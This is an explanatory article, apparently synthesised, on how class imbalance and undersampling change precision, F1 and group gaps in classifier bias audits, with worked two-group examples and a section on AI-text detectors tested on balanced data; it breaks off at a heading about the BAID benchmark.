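# Class imbalance and undersampling in bias audits of classifiers: how resampling changes the conclusions about group performance

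## Precision, recall and F1 when one class is rare

A bias audit compares how well a classifier works for different groups of people. A classifier here is a program that sorts cases into two classes, such as patients with and without a disease, or texts written by machines and by people. The auditor runs it on test data that come with the right answers, computes one or more performance measures for each group, and looks for gaps. Researchers also call this disaggregated evaluation (Barocas, Krones and colleagues, 2021, *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*). The aim may be to find groups that a system serves badly, or to certify that there are none. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, give the example of a tool that predicts reoffending and wrongly flags some groups too often. Software for such checks has existed since at least 2018,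 when Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues released *Aequitas*, an open-source audit toolkit.

New York City law defines a bias audit more narrowly. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that, under Local Law 144, an audit of hiring software must at least report how often the software selects people of each sex and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and the ratios between those rates. The law does not require the audit to measure whether the selections were correct. Class imbalance is a problem for audits that do measure correctness.

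Bias audits usually treat a gap between groups as evidence of unfairness. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) warn that this inference is unreliable because the groups' data often differ in ways that change the measures by themselves. One such difference is how common the outcome is. Auditors also change this deliberately when they discard examples of the common class to balance the test data.

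### The confusion matrix

The positive class is the outcome that the classifier exists to flag, such as disease. Everything else is the negative class. Crossing the true class with the classifier's decision gives four counts, which together make up the confusion matrix. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, work through a case with 1,000 people or objects, 100 of them positive:

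| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 80 true positives (TP) | 20 false negatives (FN) | 100 |
| Truly negative | 90 false positives (FP) | 810 true negatives (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, or base rate (π) | share of cases that are truly positive | (TP + FN) / all | 0.100 |
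| Recall, or true positive rate (TPR) | share of positives that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.800 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | share of negatives that it wrongly flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.100 |
| Specificity | share of negatives that it rightly leaves alone | 1 − FPR | 0.900 |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.471 |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.593 |
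| Balanced accuracy | average of recall and specificity | (TPR + 1 − FPR) / 2 | 0.850 |

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is 0.890 here. It is a poor guide when positives are rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a rule that never flags anybody is 99% accurate, although its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as guessing. Auditors of imbalanced data therefore tend to report precision, recall and F1. But F1 does not depend on the number of true negatives. When Baygin and colleagues raised that number from 0 to 10,000 and kept the other three counts fixed, F1 stayed at 0.900.

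Most classifiers produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the classifier flags a case. In a simulated test set of 2,000 cases, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.28 raised recall from 0.82 to 0.95, but it also raised the false positive rate from 0.06 to 0.19 and lowered precision from 0.60 to 0.35. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off at every threshold, with recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal. The area under the curve equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random negative, with ties counting one half. Average precision is a similar summary built from precision and recall, but unlike the area under the ROC curve, it depends on prevalence.

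### How prevalence enters precision and F1

Take n cases, of which a share π is positive. There are πn positives, and the classifier flags a share TPR of them, so it makes πn × TPR true positives. There are (1 − π)n negatives, and it flags a share FPR of those, which makes (1 − π)n × FPR false positives. Precision is the true positives divided by everything flagged. The n cancels:

precision = πTPR / (πTPR + (1 − π)FPR)

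F1 also needs the false negatives, and there are πn × (1 − TPR) of them. Putting the three counts into 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) and collecting terms gives:

F1 = 2πTPR / (πTPR + (1 − π)FPR + π)

If an auditor keeps only a random share k of the negatives, false positives fall on average to k × FP and true negatives to k × TN. The false positive rate becomes kFP / (kFP + kTN), which equals the original rate because k cancels. Recall doesn't change either, because it is calculated only from actual positives. But precision becomes TP / (TP + kFP) and F1 becomes 2TP / (2TP + kFP + FN), so both rise as k falls, provided the classifier makes some false positives.

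In a second tutorial, *Model validation in machine learning*, Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026) construct two cohorts that differ only in the number of negatives, with numbers small enough to check by hand. The distribution of the classifier's scores for positives is the same in both cohorts, as is the separate distribution of its scores for negatives.

| | 50% prevalence | 5% prevalence |
|---|---|---|
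| Positives / negatives | 100 / 100 | 100 / 1,900 |
| TP, FN | 68, 32 | 68, 32 |
| FP, TN | 4, 96 | 76, 1,824 |
| Specificity | 96% | 96% |
| Recall | 68% | 68% |
| Precision | 94.4% | 47.2% |
| F1 | 79.1% | 55.7% |

The formula gives the same result. At 5% prevalence, true positives make up 0.05 × 0.68 = 0.034 of all cases and false positives 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.038, so precision is 0.034 / 0.072 = 47.2%. An auditor who discarded 1,800 of the larger cohort's 1,900 negatives would expect precision to double, with the same classifier and threshold. F1 changes less because it averages precision with recall, which stays the same. But F1 also falls sharply at more extreme prevalences. With recall at 0.80 and specificity at 0.90, lowering prevalence from 50% to 0.1% reduces precision from 0.889 to 0.008 and F1 from 0.842 to 0.016, while balanced accuracy remains 0.850.

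These cohorts are artificial, but *Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) measured the same effect on real data, though from financial markets and not about people. Its detector scans the price of stock-index futures and flags a stretch of time as an economic announcement if the price jumps within two minutes. Official release dates show which flags were right. On the first Fridays of the month, when 82% of the 200 candidate windows held a real announcement, 111 of 122 flags were correct, a precision of 0.91. On a wider set of business days, with 1,569 windows and a prevalence of 10.5%, only 109 of 596 flags were correct, a precision of 0.183. Recall, calculated from the counts, was about two thirds in both pools. The formula gives a precision of 0.177 for the low-prevalence pool, close to the measured 0.183.

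They also ran the detector on a pool that contained only positive windows. Its precision there was perfect because false positives are impossible without negatives. The detector had a scaling error that made it fire on about 36% of ordinary windows, which no test at 100% prevalence could have revealed.

Prevalence can also change which of two classifiers looks better. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) compares two "judges", classifiers that flag rule violations in the output of language models, on data with 8.3% violations. Judge A has a recall of 0.76 and a specificity of 0.85; Judge B has 0.57 and 0.92. B has the higher F1, roughly 0.47 to 0.45, but at 50% prevalence the same rates would put A ahead, about 0.80 to 0.69. When negatives are plentiful, B's lower false positive rate affects F1 more than A's extra recall does, and balancing the classes removes most of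 that advantage. In *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026), which studies detectors of AI-generated images, a prevalence of 1% similarly reverses the practical reading of the main results. At that prevalence, one detector has a precision of 0.57 and a combination of several detectors only 0.13, because the combination's false positive rate is 9.4 times as high.

All of this assumes that recall and the false positive rate stay fixed. Randomly discarding examples within a class leaves them fixed, apart from sampling noise, but the assumption may fail when prevalence differs between two real populations. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, separate two situations. If the class causes the features, as an infection causes fever, an epidemic makes more people ill without changing the symptoms, so both rates stay the same. If the features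 cause the class, as free time and good weather decide whether somebody plays golf, a change in prevalence probably comes from a change in the distribution of the features, and the rates are likely to change too. Even when the class causes the features, the rates can change if a class has subgroups whose proportions shift.

Under label shift, groups differ in prevalence, but the features within each class have the same distribution in every group. Pfohl and colleagues show that, under label shift, a classifier that does not use group membership has equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups. Its precision will generally still differ. Whether label shift holds for a given pair of groups is an empirical question that cannot be answered from the class ratio alone.

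### Undersampling, reweighting, and the data they act on

Undersampling randomly discards examples of the majority class until the classes are closer in size. Reweighting keeps every example but counts some more than others. In the cohort with 5% prevalence, an auditor could give each negative a weight of 1/19. The 76 false positives would then count as 4 and the 1,824 true negatives as 96, which gives a precision of 94.4%.

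Undersampling reaches that number only on average. A random hundred of the 1,900 negatives will usually contain between two and six false positives, so precision could be anywhere from about 92% to 97%. *The Vocabulary of Flaky Tests in Swift* (2026), a study of software tests that fail unpredictably, retained 91 negatives. F1 varied by several points depending on which 91 were kept, so the study repeated the draw 30 times. Discarding negatives also wastes labels, which can be expensive, as Collot and colleagues point out. Balanced accuracy avoids both problems. It equals plain accuracy on a test set with as many positives as negatives. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026), a study of reasoning in language models, describes it as weighting the two classes equally without drawing a new sample.

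Either operation can be applied to the test data or the training data, with different consequences. Resampling the test data doesn't change the classifier or its scores, so any change in the reported gap is a change in the measurement. Resampling the training data produces a different model. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) describes it as a deliberate distortion of the class prior, meaning the share of positives in the training data. A model trained on 50% positives will tend to give higher scores than one trained on 5%, so at the same threshold it flags more cases, which can also change recall and the false positive rate.

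Published studies differ in which data they resample. *An Empirical Study on the Classification of Bug Reports with Machine Learning* (2025) balanced its training data and left the test sets unbalanced. The Swift study undersampled its whole corpus before splitting it, so about half of its test data were positive, compared with a natural rate of 0.4%. It warns that its precision figures reflect this artificial ratio.

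*How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026) tests rain forecasts under every combination of two ways of sampling the training data and two ways of sampling the test data. On a test set that overrepresented wet weather, a model appeared to predict too little rain at every intensity. On a representative test set, the same model predicted too much light rain. A developer relying on the first test set would therefore increase light-rain forecasts that were already too high.

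A representative test set has the classes at their natural prevalence, meaning their prevalence in the population where people use the classifier. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, recommend that final test data ideally match this prevalence, but acknowledge that it is usually unknown. *Elicitation format changes zero-shot classification accuracy in a medical vision-language model* (2026) applies a stricter rule. The study tested a model on tissue images, in part using balanced samples of 200 images from each of nine classes, and it treats no result from these samples as a property of the model until the result has been checked at natural prevalence. One of the study's conclusions reversed under that check.

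### Three meanings of "balanced"

In the fairness literature, a "balanced" dataset often has equal numbers of people from each group. *Auditing and Mitigating Bias in Gender Classification Algorithms* (2025), for example, scores face datasets by how evenly they cover combinations of age, gender and race. Elsewhere, "balanced" means having as many positives as negatives, either in the whole test set or within every group. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 people from each of two groups, with a prevalence of 20% in group A and 5% in group B, and balances the classes by discarding negatives at random.

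| What is equal | Group A: positives / negatives | Group B: positives / negatives | Prevalence in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group sizes | 200 / 800 | 50 / 950 | 20% and 5% |
| Class sizes overall | 200 / 114 | 50 / 136 | 64% and 27% |
| Class sizes within each group | 200 / 200 | 50 / 50 | 50% and 50% |

Equalizing group sizes leaves each group's prevalence unchanged. Equalizing class sizes overall makes the test set half positive and raises prevalence in both groups, but the groups' prevalences remain far apart. Only equalizing class sizes within each group gives both groups the same prevalence, so that different base rates can no longer produce a gap in precision or F1. Group B then has 100 people, compared with 400 in the other group, and its false positive rate is estimated from only 50 of the 950 negatives the auditor had.

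## A two-group audit by hand: undersampling removes, shrinks or reverses a gap

In this invented example, a classifier flags 80% of the positives and 10% of the negatives in each of two groups. Group A has 10,000 people, 20% of them positive, and Group B has 2,000 people, 5% of them positive. Every count equals its expected value, so the results don't yet include random variation.

| | Group A | Group B |
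|---|---|---|
| Positives / negatives | 2,000 / 8,000 | 100 / 1,900 |
| TP, FN | 1,600, 400 | 80, 20 |
| FP, TN | 800, 7,200 | 190, 1,710 |
| Precision | 0.667 | 0.296 |
| F1 | 0.727 | 0.432 |

An auditor who looked only at precision would correctly report that two in three flags are right in A and fewer than one in three in B, but would miss that the classifier makes errors at the same rates in both groups. B has lower precision because it has 19 negatives for every positive, while A has four.

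### Balancing each group, or balancing the pool

Suppose the auditor now undersamples the negatives within each group to match the number of positives. This keeps 2,000 of A's 8,000 negatives and 100 of B's 1,900. On average, 200 false positives remain in A and 10 in B. Precision becomes 1,600 / 1,800 in A and 80 / 90 in B. Both equal 0.889, and F1 is 0.842 in both groups, so the gap disappears.

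Another auditor might balance the test set as a whole, ignoring group membership, which would shrink the gap but not remove it. The pool holds 2,100 positives and 9,900 negatives, so this auditor would keep a random 2,100 of the negatives (21.2%), about 1,697 from A and 403 from B.

| Test data | Prevalence in A and B | Precision in A and B | Gap | F1 in A and B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 20%, 5% | 0.667, 0.296 | 0.370 | 0.727, 0.432 | 0.295 |
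| Pooled negatives cut to 1:1 | 54%, 20% | 0.904, 0.665 | 0.239 | 0.849, 0.726 | 0.123 |
| Negatives cut to 1:1 in each group | 50%, 50% | 0.889, 0.889 | 0 | 0.842, 0.842 | 0 |

The odds of being positive, meaning the number of positives divided by the number of negatives, are 0.25 in A and 0.0526 in B, so A's odds are 4.75 times B's. Keeping 21.2% of all negatives multiplies both groups' odds by 4.71. They rise to 1.18 and 0.248, and A's are still 4.75 times B's. Balancing within groups instead keeps one in four negatives in A and one in 19 in B, which brings both groups' odds to 1.

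Precision behaves the same way when written as odds, meaning right flags divided by wrong flags:

TP / FP = (positives / negatives) × (TPR / FPR)

The ratio TPR / FPR, which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio, is 8 in both groups. On the full data, A has 0.25 × 8 = 2 correct flags for every wrong one, and B has 0.42. Using the same sampling rate in both groups multiplies both numbers by 4.71, so it cannot make them equal.

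Pooled undersampling can also widen the gap in precision. Precision lies between 0 and 1, so a fixed ratio between two odds produces a large difference when the two precisions are on either side of one half, and a small one when both are close to 0 or both close to 1. In the example, the full-data gap of 0.370 is already almost as wide as a ratio of 4.75 allows, so pooled undersampling could shrink it but hardly widen it. If the outcome is rarer, at 2% in A and 0.5% in B, with the same recall and false positive rate, precision on all the data is 0.140 in A and 0.039 in B, a gap of 0.10. After pooled balancing, precision is 0.902 in A and 0.693 in B, and the gap doubles to 0.21.

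Pooled results also depend on how many people the auditor recruited from each group. With 10,000 people from B instead of 2,000, the pool would have seven negatives per positive, and pooled balancing would give precisions of 0.933 and 0.747 for the same classifier and populations. Full-data precision and within-group balanced precision would not change.

### When balancing reverses the gap

Suppose the classifier now wrongly flags only 5% of B's negatives and nothing else changes. It still finds the same share of positives in both groups, but its false positive rate is half as high in B as in A.

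| Test data | Precision in A and B | F1 in A and B |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.667, 0.457 | 0.727, 0.582 |
| Pooled negatives cut to 1:1 | 0.904, 0.799 | 0.849, 0.799 |
| Negatives cut to 1:1 in each group | 0.889, 0.941 | 0.842, 0.865 |

B has lower precision than A on all the data, but higher precision after balancing within groups. B's likelihood ratio is 16, twice A's 8, but on all the data A's odds of being positive are 4.75 times B's, which more than offsets that advantage. In this example, the precision gap reverses whenever B's false positive rate is between 0.021 and 0.10. Below 0.021, B would have higher precision even on all the data.

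*Bootstrap Estimate Evaluation*, part of the documentation for the open-source audit toolkit EquiBoots, includes a worked example similar to that last case. Prevalence is 0.122 lower among Black people than among White people, yet precision is 0.141 higher because the false positive rate is 0.056 lower. Precision would still be higher for Black people after balancing within groups.

Full-data precision is the probability that a flagged member of the group is truly positive. It matters to someone who has been flagged and to an official deciding how to respond. In B, 95 of the 175 flagged people are false alarms, and resampling the test set does not change that. An auditor who published only the balanced figure of 0.941 would lead readers to think that flags in B are nearly always right.

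Precision at 50% prevalence equals TPR / (TPR + FPR), so it combines the two rates into one number and leaves out the base rate. It helps show whether the classifier separates positives from negatives less well in one group than in another, but it describes a hypothetical version of B in which half the people are positive. The pooled row is less useful because it neither describes the groups as they are nor gives them a common prevalence, and it mixes the classifier's errors with the effects of how the auditor recruited people. Whether an audit should count different base rates as an injustice in themselves is a separate dispute.

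### Weighting the negatives instead of discarding them

All of these calculations can be done without discarding data. In the original example, weighting A's negatives by 1/4 and B's by 1/19 reduces the false positive counts to 200 in A and 10 in B, so precision is again 0.889 in both groups.

Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019), in *Master your Metrics with Calibration*, give the general rule. To find what precision would be at a reference prevalence π₀, when the test data have prevalence π, multiply the false positives by

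w = π(1 − π₀) / (π₀(1 − π))

and compute TP / (TP + w × FP). They call the result calibrated precision. The name can mislead, because this kind of calibration has nothing to do with whether predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. "Prevalence-calibrated" is clearer.

The rule replaces an older, slower method. *Facing Imbalanced Data* (Jeni, Cohn and De la Torre, 2013) recommended reporting scores normalized for class imbalance alongside the ordinary ones. The normalized scores were averages over many random undersamplings of the test set to the chosen ratio. Siblini and colleagues ran that procedure 1,000 times for each of several reference prevalences, on credit card data in which 0.17% of transactions were fraudulent. The average areas under the precision-recall curve nearly matched the values from the formula. The match is also slightly inexact in group B, where precision averages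 about 0.890 over many draws and the weighted value is 0.889, because precision is a curved function of the number of false positives.

Replacing π with π₀ in the F1 formula gives F1 at the reference prevalence. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a study of methods for controlling language models, uses this prevalence-calibrated F1.

The reference prevalence need not be 50%. For comparing a disease model on children, adults and elderly people, Siblini and colleagues suggest using the average prevalence over the groups. For A and B the simple average is 12.5%, and at that prevalence both groups have a precision of 0.533. The weight for A's negatives is then 1.75, which is above one because 12.5% is below A's actual prevalence. To reach 12.5% by undersampling instead, an auditor would have to discard positives from A, which are scarcer than its negatives.

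The choice of reference prevalence changes the size of a gap. In the version of the example where B has the lower false positive rate, B's lead in precision is 0.05 at 50% prevalence and 0.16 at 12.5%. The direction of a precision gap stays the same at every reference prevalence, because precision depends only on the likelihood ratio when both groups have the same prevalence. The direction of an F1 gap can change. If one group has higher recall and the other has a lower false positive rate, the reference prevalence can determine which group has the higher F1, as it can when comparing two classifiers. An auditor who reports F1 at a single reference prevalence therefore has to justify choosing that prevalence.

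An auditor could avoid the choice by plotting precision against prevalence, with one curve for each group. Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020) developed this type of plot to compare classifiers in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, and recommend similar plots for F1. With equal error rates, the curves for A and B coincide, and marking each group's own prevalence on its curve shows that the full-data gap comes from the difference in prevalence. With B's lower false positive rate, B's curve lies above A's everywhere, but B's mark is lower because its prevalence is lower.

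In *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, Opitz (2024) describes prevalence calibration as multiplying each true class's counts in the confusion matrix by a constant so that all classes have the same total. Plain accuracy then equals balanced accuracy, which is 0.85 for both groups in the original example. Opitz also points out that someone who knows the recall of each class can estimate precision at a new prevalence, but cannot work out recall from precision at the old prevalence alone. Readers can therefore compute every row of the tables above if an audit publishes recall, the false positive rate and the class counts for each group, but not if it publishes only balanced F1.

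Like undersampling, these weights depend only on a person's true class, so they cannot correct for groups whose positives have different features. Weights based on features or scores are a different method.

### What discarded negatives cost

So far every count has equalled its expected value. In a real audit, the false positive rate is an estimate with standard error √(FPR × (1 − FPR) / n), where n is the number of negatives. Within-group balancing reduces the precision of B's estimate most, because B has the fewest positives and therefore keeps the fewest negatives.

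| Test data | Negatives kept in B | Standard error of B's FPR | 95% interval for B's FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 1,900 | 0.007 | 0.087 to 0.114 |
| Pooled negatives cut to 1:1 | 403 | 0.015 | 0.074 to 0.133 |
| Negatives cut to 1:1 in each group | 100 | 0.030 | 0.055 to 0.174 |

The intervals here are Wilson score intervals, which behave better than the textbook formula when counts are small. Undersampling loses enough precision to hide real differences. If B's false positive rate is 0.05 and A's is 0.10, the difference is about eight standard errors on all the data, but just over two after balancing within groups.

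Undersampling can also create differences when the classifier has the same error rates in both groups. In a single balanced draw, B's precision may be anywhere from 0.833 to 0.941, while A's will stay within about one percentage point of 0.889. An auditor who draws once could report that B is about five points behind or ahead of A.

Brabec and colleagues demonstrated the problem using an image model that identified agamas, a kind of lizard, in a collection where one picture in a thousand showed one. To estimate precision at a prevalence of one in a hundred, they made thirty smaller sets of 5,000 images by randomly removing pictures without agamas. Even at that size, the sets produced precision-recall curves that scattered widely around the curve from the full data. The researchers recommend keeping every example and adjusting the measure by formula.

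Repeating the draw and averaging also helps. In B, about 95% of the variance in the false positive rate from a single balanced draw comes from discarding negatives, and averaging many draws removes it. The remaining 5% stays because the auditor tested only 1,900 negatives rather than the whole population. Averaging also doesn't improve the recall estimate, which still uses only 100 positives. The spread between draws is therefore not a confidence interval for B's performance, because a new sample of people from B would give a different result even when the average over a thousand draws hardly moves.

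Brabec and colleagues show how uncertainty in recall and the false positive rate carries over to precision. The lower bound on precision combines the low end of the confidence interval for recall with the high end of the interval for the false positive rate, and the upper bound does the reverse. If each interval has 95% confidence, the resulting range for precision has at least 90%. For group B at 50% prevalence, using simple intervals of ±1.96 standard errors, the range is 0.864 to 0.910 with all the negatives and 0.820 to 0.955 with 100 of them.

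Estimating a low false positive rate takes especially many negatives, because the error matters relative to the rate. In an example from the same paper, a classifier has a recall of 0.6, known to within 0.06, and a false positive rate of 0.001. If the false positive rate is known to within 0.0001, precision is uncertain by at most 0.1 at any prevalence. If it is known only to within 0.0005, this upper bound rises to 0.5, and the actual range is as wide as 0.31 at the worst prevalence. With 10,000 negatives, the false positive rate would be estimated from only about ten false positives.

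### Intervals and tests in audit toolkits

Current toolkits mostly obtain confidence intervals by bootstrapping. *Confidence Interval Estimation*, a guide to the open-source Python toolkit Fairlearn, describes drawing a new dataset of the original size from the test data, with replacement, and computing the measure for every group. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of results, which gives the interval. Bootstrapping imitates the variation that a new sample of people would bring and, unlike undersampling, is not meant to change the class ratio.

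The guide describes about 100 resamples as reasonable in practice, while EquiBoots recommends more than 5,000. More resamples make the interval steadier but add no information about the population, because they all draw on the same twenty people. Fairlearn warns against treating overlapping intervals as proof that two groups are equal. It is better to compute an interval for the difference directly, which Fairlearn's software can do.

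Fairlearn's MetricFrame, which splits measures by group, can also handle prevalence weights, because it accepts an array with one value per person for each measure. In a bootstrap, weights fixed in advance would balance the classes only on average, since an ordinary resample of B might contain 90 positives or 110. Recomputing the weights in each resample solves this, as does a stratified bootstrap, which draws positives and negatives separately so that their numbers stay fixed. EquiBoots has a setting for stratifying by outcome and another called "balanced". Before using any setting with that name, an auditor should check whether it equalizes groups or classes.

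Sutariya and Petersen (2025) go further in *meval*, a toolkit intended mainly for medical imaging. They argue that precision-recall curves and F1 are not meaningfully comparable between groups with different base rates. The toolkit offers alternatives, including balanced accuracy and the area under the ROC curve. It computes Wilson intervals for simple proportions and uses the stratified bootstrap when a measure needs both classes and the group is small. To test a gap, it shuffles group membership many times, checks how often the shuffled groups differ by at least as much, and then corrects for the number of groups tested. In a model for detecting malignant skin lesions, accuracy differed significantly between several groups, but the area under the ROC curve did not. Sutariya and Petersen attribute the accuracy gaps mainly to differences in base rates.

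Leaving F1 out of group comparisons is sensible when the aim is to compare error rates. The audit should still report precision at natural prevalence, because most people flagged in B are flagged wrongly.

### How many people a comparison needs

An auditor can work out before collecting data whether a comparison has any chance of succeeding. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the total number of people needed to detect a gap of size d:

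n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ_A² / p + σ_B² / (1 − p)) / d²

Here p is group A's share of the sample. For a test at the usual 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting the gap, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. The variance σ² is TPR(1 − TPR) / π for recall, because only the positives, a share π of the people tested, count toward recall. For the false positive rate, it is FPR(1 − FPR) / (1 − π).

With recall near 0.80, the variance is 0.8 in A and 3.2 in B. The most efficient design samples each group in proportion to σ, the square root of the variance, so B should supply two thirds of the people although it is the smaller group. Detecting a recall gap of 0.10 takes about 1,900 people from A and 3,800 from B. The auditor in the example has 12,000 people, more than twice that total, but only 2,000 are from B. The smallest recall gap the audit would detect 80% of the time is therefore about 0.115. Adding people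 from A would hardly lower this figure, and reweighting B's negatives would not lower it at all, because the limit comes from B having only 100 positives.

Undersampling does make a gap in the false positive rate harder to detect. With both rates near 0.10, the smallest gap the audit would reliably detect is 0.021 on all the data and 0.086 after balancing within groups. An auditor who balanced the data could therefore miss a false positive rate in B that was 50% higher than the rate in A.

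Real groups are often much smaller. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), an evaluation of fairness adjustments to an early-warning system, reports results for 42 people whose gender was unknown. The model's recall for them was 0.667 (95% interval 0.44 to 0.88), and its false positive rate was 0.125 (0 to 0.27). Those rates correspond to 12 of 18 positives and 3 of 24 negatives. At 50% prevalence, precision would be 0.84, but combining the ends of the two intervals gives a range from 0.62 to 1, which is too wide for a useful group comparison under any resampling scheme.

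The usual large-sample formulas also become unreliable for small groups. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) therefore uses a normal approximation only for large groups. For small ones, it draws many plausible sets of underlying rates from a Bayesian model and reports the range of gaps they imply. It measures the gap in how often the classifier flags each group, whether or not the flags are correct, but the same approach would work for recall or the false positive rate. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) compares this approach with the common shortcut of declaring a violation whenever the estimated gap exceeds a fixed limit. For one small group, the shortcut found a violation in roughly half of the random splits into training and test data, while the size-adaptive test gave the same answer in every split.

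With very few positives, a recall gap can take only a few values. If each group has one positive, recall is either 0 or 1, and the gap must be −1, 0 or 1. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024) enumerated, without using a classifier, all 553 million ways 56 people in two groups could be split between right and wrong decisions. As positives became rarer, a recall gap of exactly zero became much more likely. They acknowledge that treating every outcome as equally probable is unrealistic and that 56 people is an extreme case. But in an experiment with six kinds of classifier predicting incomes above $50,000, recall gaps between women and men also became unstable when positives were rare, and precision gaps were even less stable. At 1% prevalence, each test set held only about four positives. The instability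 may come partly from the models, because the experiment changed the training data as well as the test data.

An audit that finds no significant gap for a small group may therefore be weak evidence of equal performance. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients. They measured each disparity as the larger of the recall gap and the false positive gap. The gap between racial groups averaged 0.274 and was statistically significant for 11 of 16 diseases. The gap between patients with and without secure access to food was smaller, at 0.185, but was significant for all 16. The smallest racial group had about nine positives, compared with 123 in the smaller food-security group. The gap between age groups was 0.113 and never significant, but the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 0.33 or more. Roy and colleagues recommend reporting the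 number of positives in the smallest group and the smallest detectable gap beside every disparity.

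## AI-text detectors tested on half human, half machine-written text

AI-text detectors are programs that estimate whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Machine-written text is the positive class, so a false positive could lead to a false accusation against a human author. Researchers often test these detectors on equal numbers of human and machine-written texts, so the reported precision and F1 apply to a population in which half of all texts are machine-written. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a detector that flags 95% of machine-written essays and 5% of human ones. Its flags are correct 95% of the time when half of all essays are machine-written, but only about 16% of the time when 1% are.

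### Early evidence on non-native writers

Concern about bias in these detectors began in the months after ChatGPT's release. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) ran seven detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and 88 essays by American eighth-graders. People wrote all of the essays, but the detectors flagged an average of 61% of the TOEFL essays and 5% of the eighth-graders' essays as machine-written. All seven flagged the same 18 TOEFL essays.

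Liang and colleagues traced the gap to perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. Machine-written text tends to have low perplexity, and so does human writing with a limited vocabulary. When they had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the average share flagged fell to 12%. When ChatGPT simplified the eighth-graders' vocabulary, the share rose from 5% to 57%. The second result is harder to interpret because ChatGPT had rewritten part of those essays, so flagging them was no longer clearly an error.

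The main comparison used only human-written texts, so it could not measure precision, but the false positive rates determine the highest precision possible for a given share of machine-written texts. If 5% of essays were machine-written and a detector caught all of them, its precision would be 0.08 at a false positive rate of 61.2% and 0.50 at a rate of 5.2%.

The study was small, as its authors acknowledged, and most of its detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The two groups also differed in age and in the kind of essay they wrote. *Style as a Confound* (2026) holds author and content fixed by comparing 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. Some of its 13 detectors gave the edited version a lower AI score and others a higher one, and the shift was large enough to matter in practice for seven of them. Schnell also points to a study by Jiang and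 colleagues, who built detectors specifically for essays from the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. Those detectors separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly, with no sign of a disadvantage for non-native writers.

### The BAID benchmark

Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested for bias on a much larger scale. Their benchmark has 208,166 pairs of documents, each made up of a human text and a rewrite of it by GPT-4.1 or Claude Sonnet 3.7. They instructed the models to keep the text's meaning and imitate the style of the author's group. The pairs cover 41 subgroups, defined by demographics, age, school grade, dialect, formality, political leaning or topic. The smallest subgroup, ninth-graders, has 52 pairs, and the largest, African American Vernacular English, has 19,180.

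The study ran four detectors at their default thresholds and reported precision, recall and F1 for every subgroup. Desklib, E5 and Radar are neural networks. ZipPy measures how well a text compresses together with a sample of machine-written text, on the assumption that similar texts compress better together.

Because every human text is paired with a machine-written one, the classes are balanced within every subgroup and no texts have to be discarded. But the benchmark's precision and F1 figures don't apply to settings where machine-written text is rare.

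### A detector that gives every text the same answer

ZipPy has a precision of 0.50, a recall of 0.99 and an F1 of 0.67 for both Standard American English and "Gen Z" English, and its results are almost the same for every age group and topic. Basu and colleagues count these among its better results, since its F1 for demographic groups is below 0.30.

Any classifier that puts nearly every case in the positive class would get these scores. Its recall is close to 1 because it misses almost no positives, and its precision equals the prevalence π, because the cases it flags are simply the whole test set. F1 is then

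F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

which is 0.67 at a prevalence of 50%. With 5% positives it would be about 0.10. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves a related result: if a classifier gives every case the same score, and so has no information at all, labelling everything positive maximizes its expected F1. An F1 of 0.67 on balanced data is therefore the score to beat, and a detector can fall below it while being more informative than one that reaches it.

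Accuracy has the same weakness when the test set is unbalanced. *The accuracy-bias trade-offs in AI text detection tools* tests three commercial detectors on 72 journal abstracts and two machine-written versions of each, so two thirds of the texts are machine-written. A detector that flagged every text would be 67% accurate. ZeroGPT reached 64%, DetectGPT 55% and GPTZero 97%. ZeroGPT wrongly flagged 7 of 36 abstracts by native authors and 5 of 36 by non-native authors, while DetectGPT wrongly flagged 10 and 13. These differences of two or three abstracts are well within sampling error.

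### Which class is positive in BAID?

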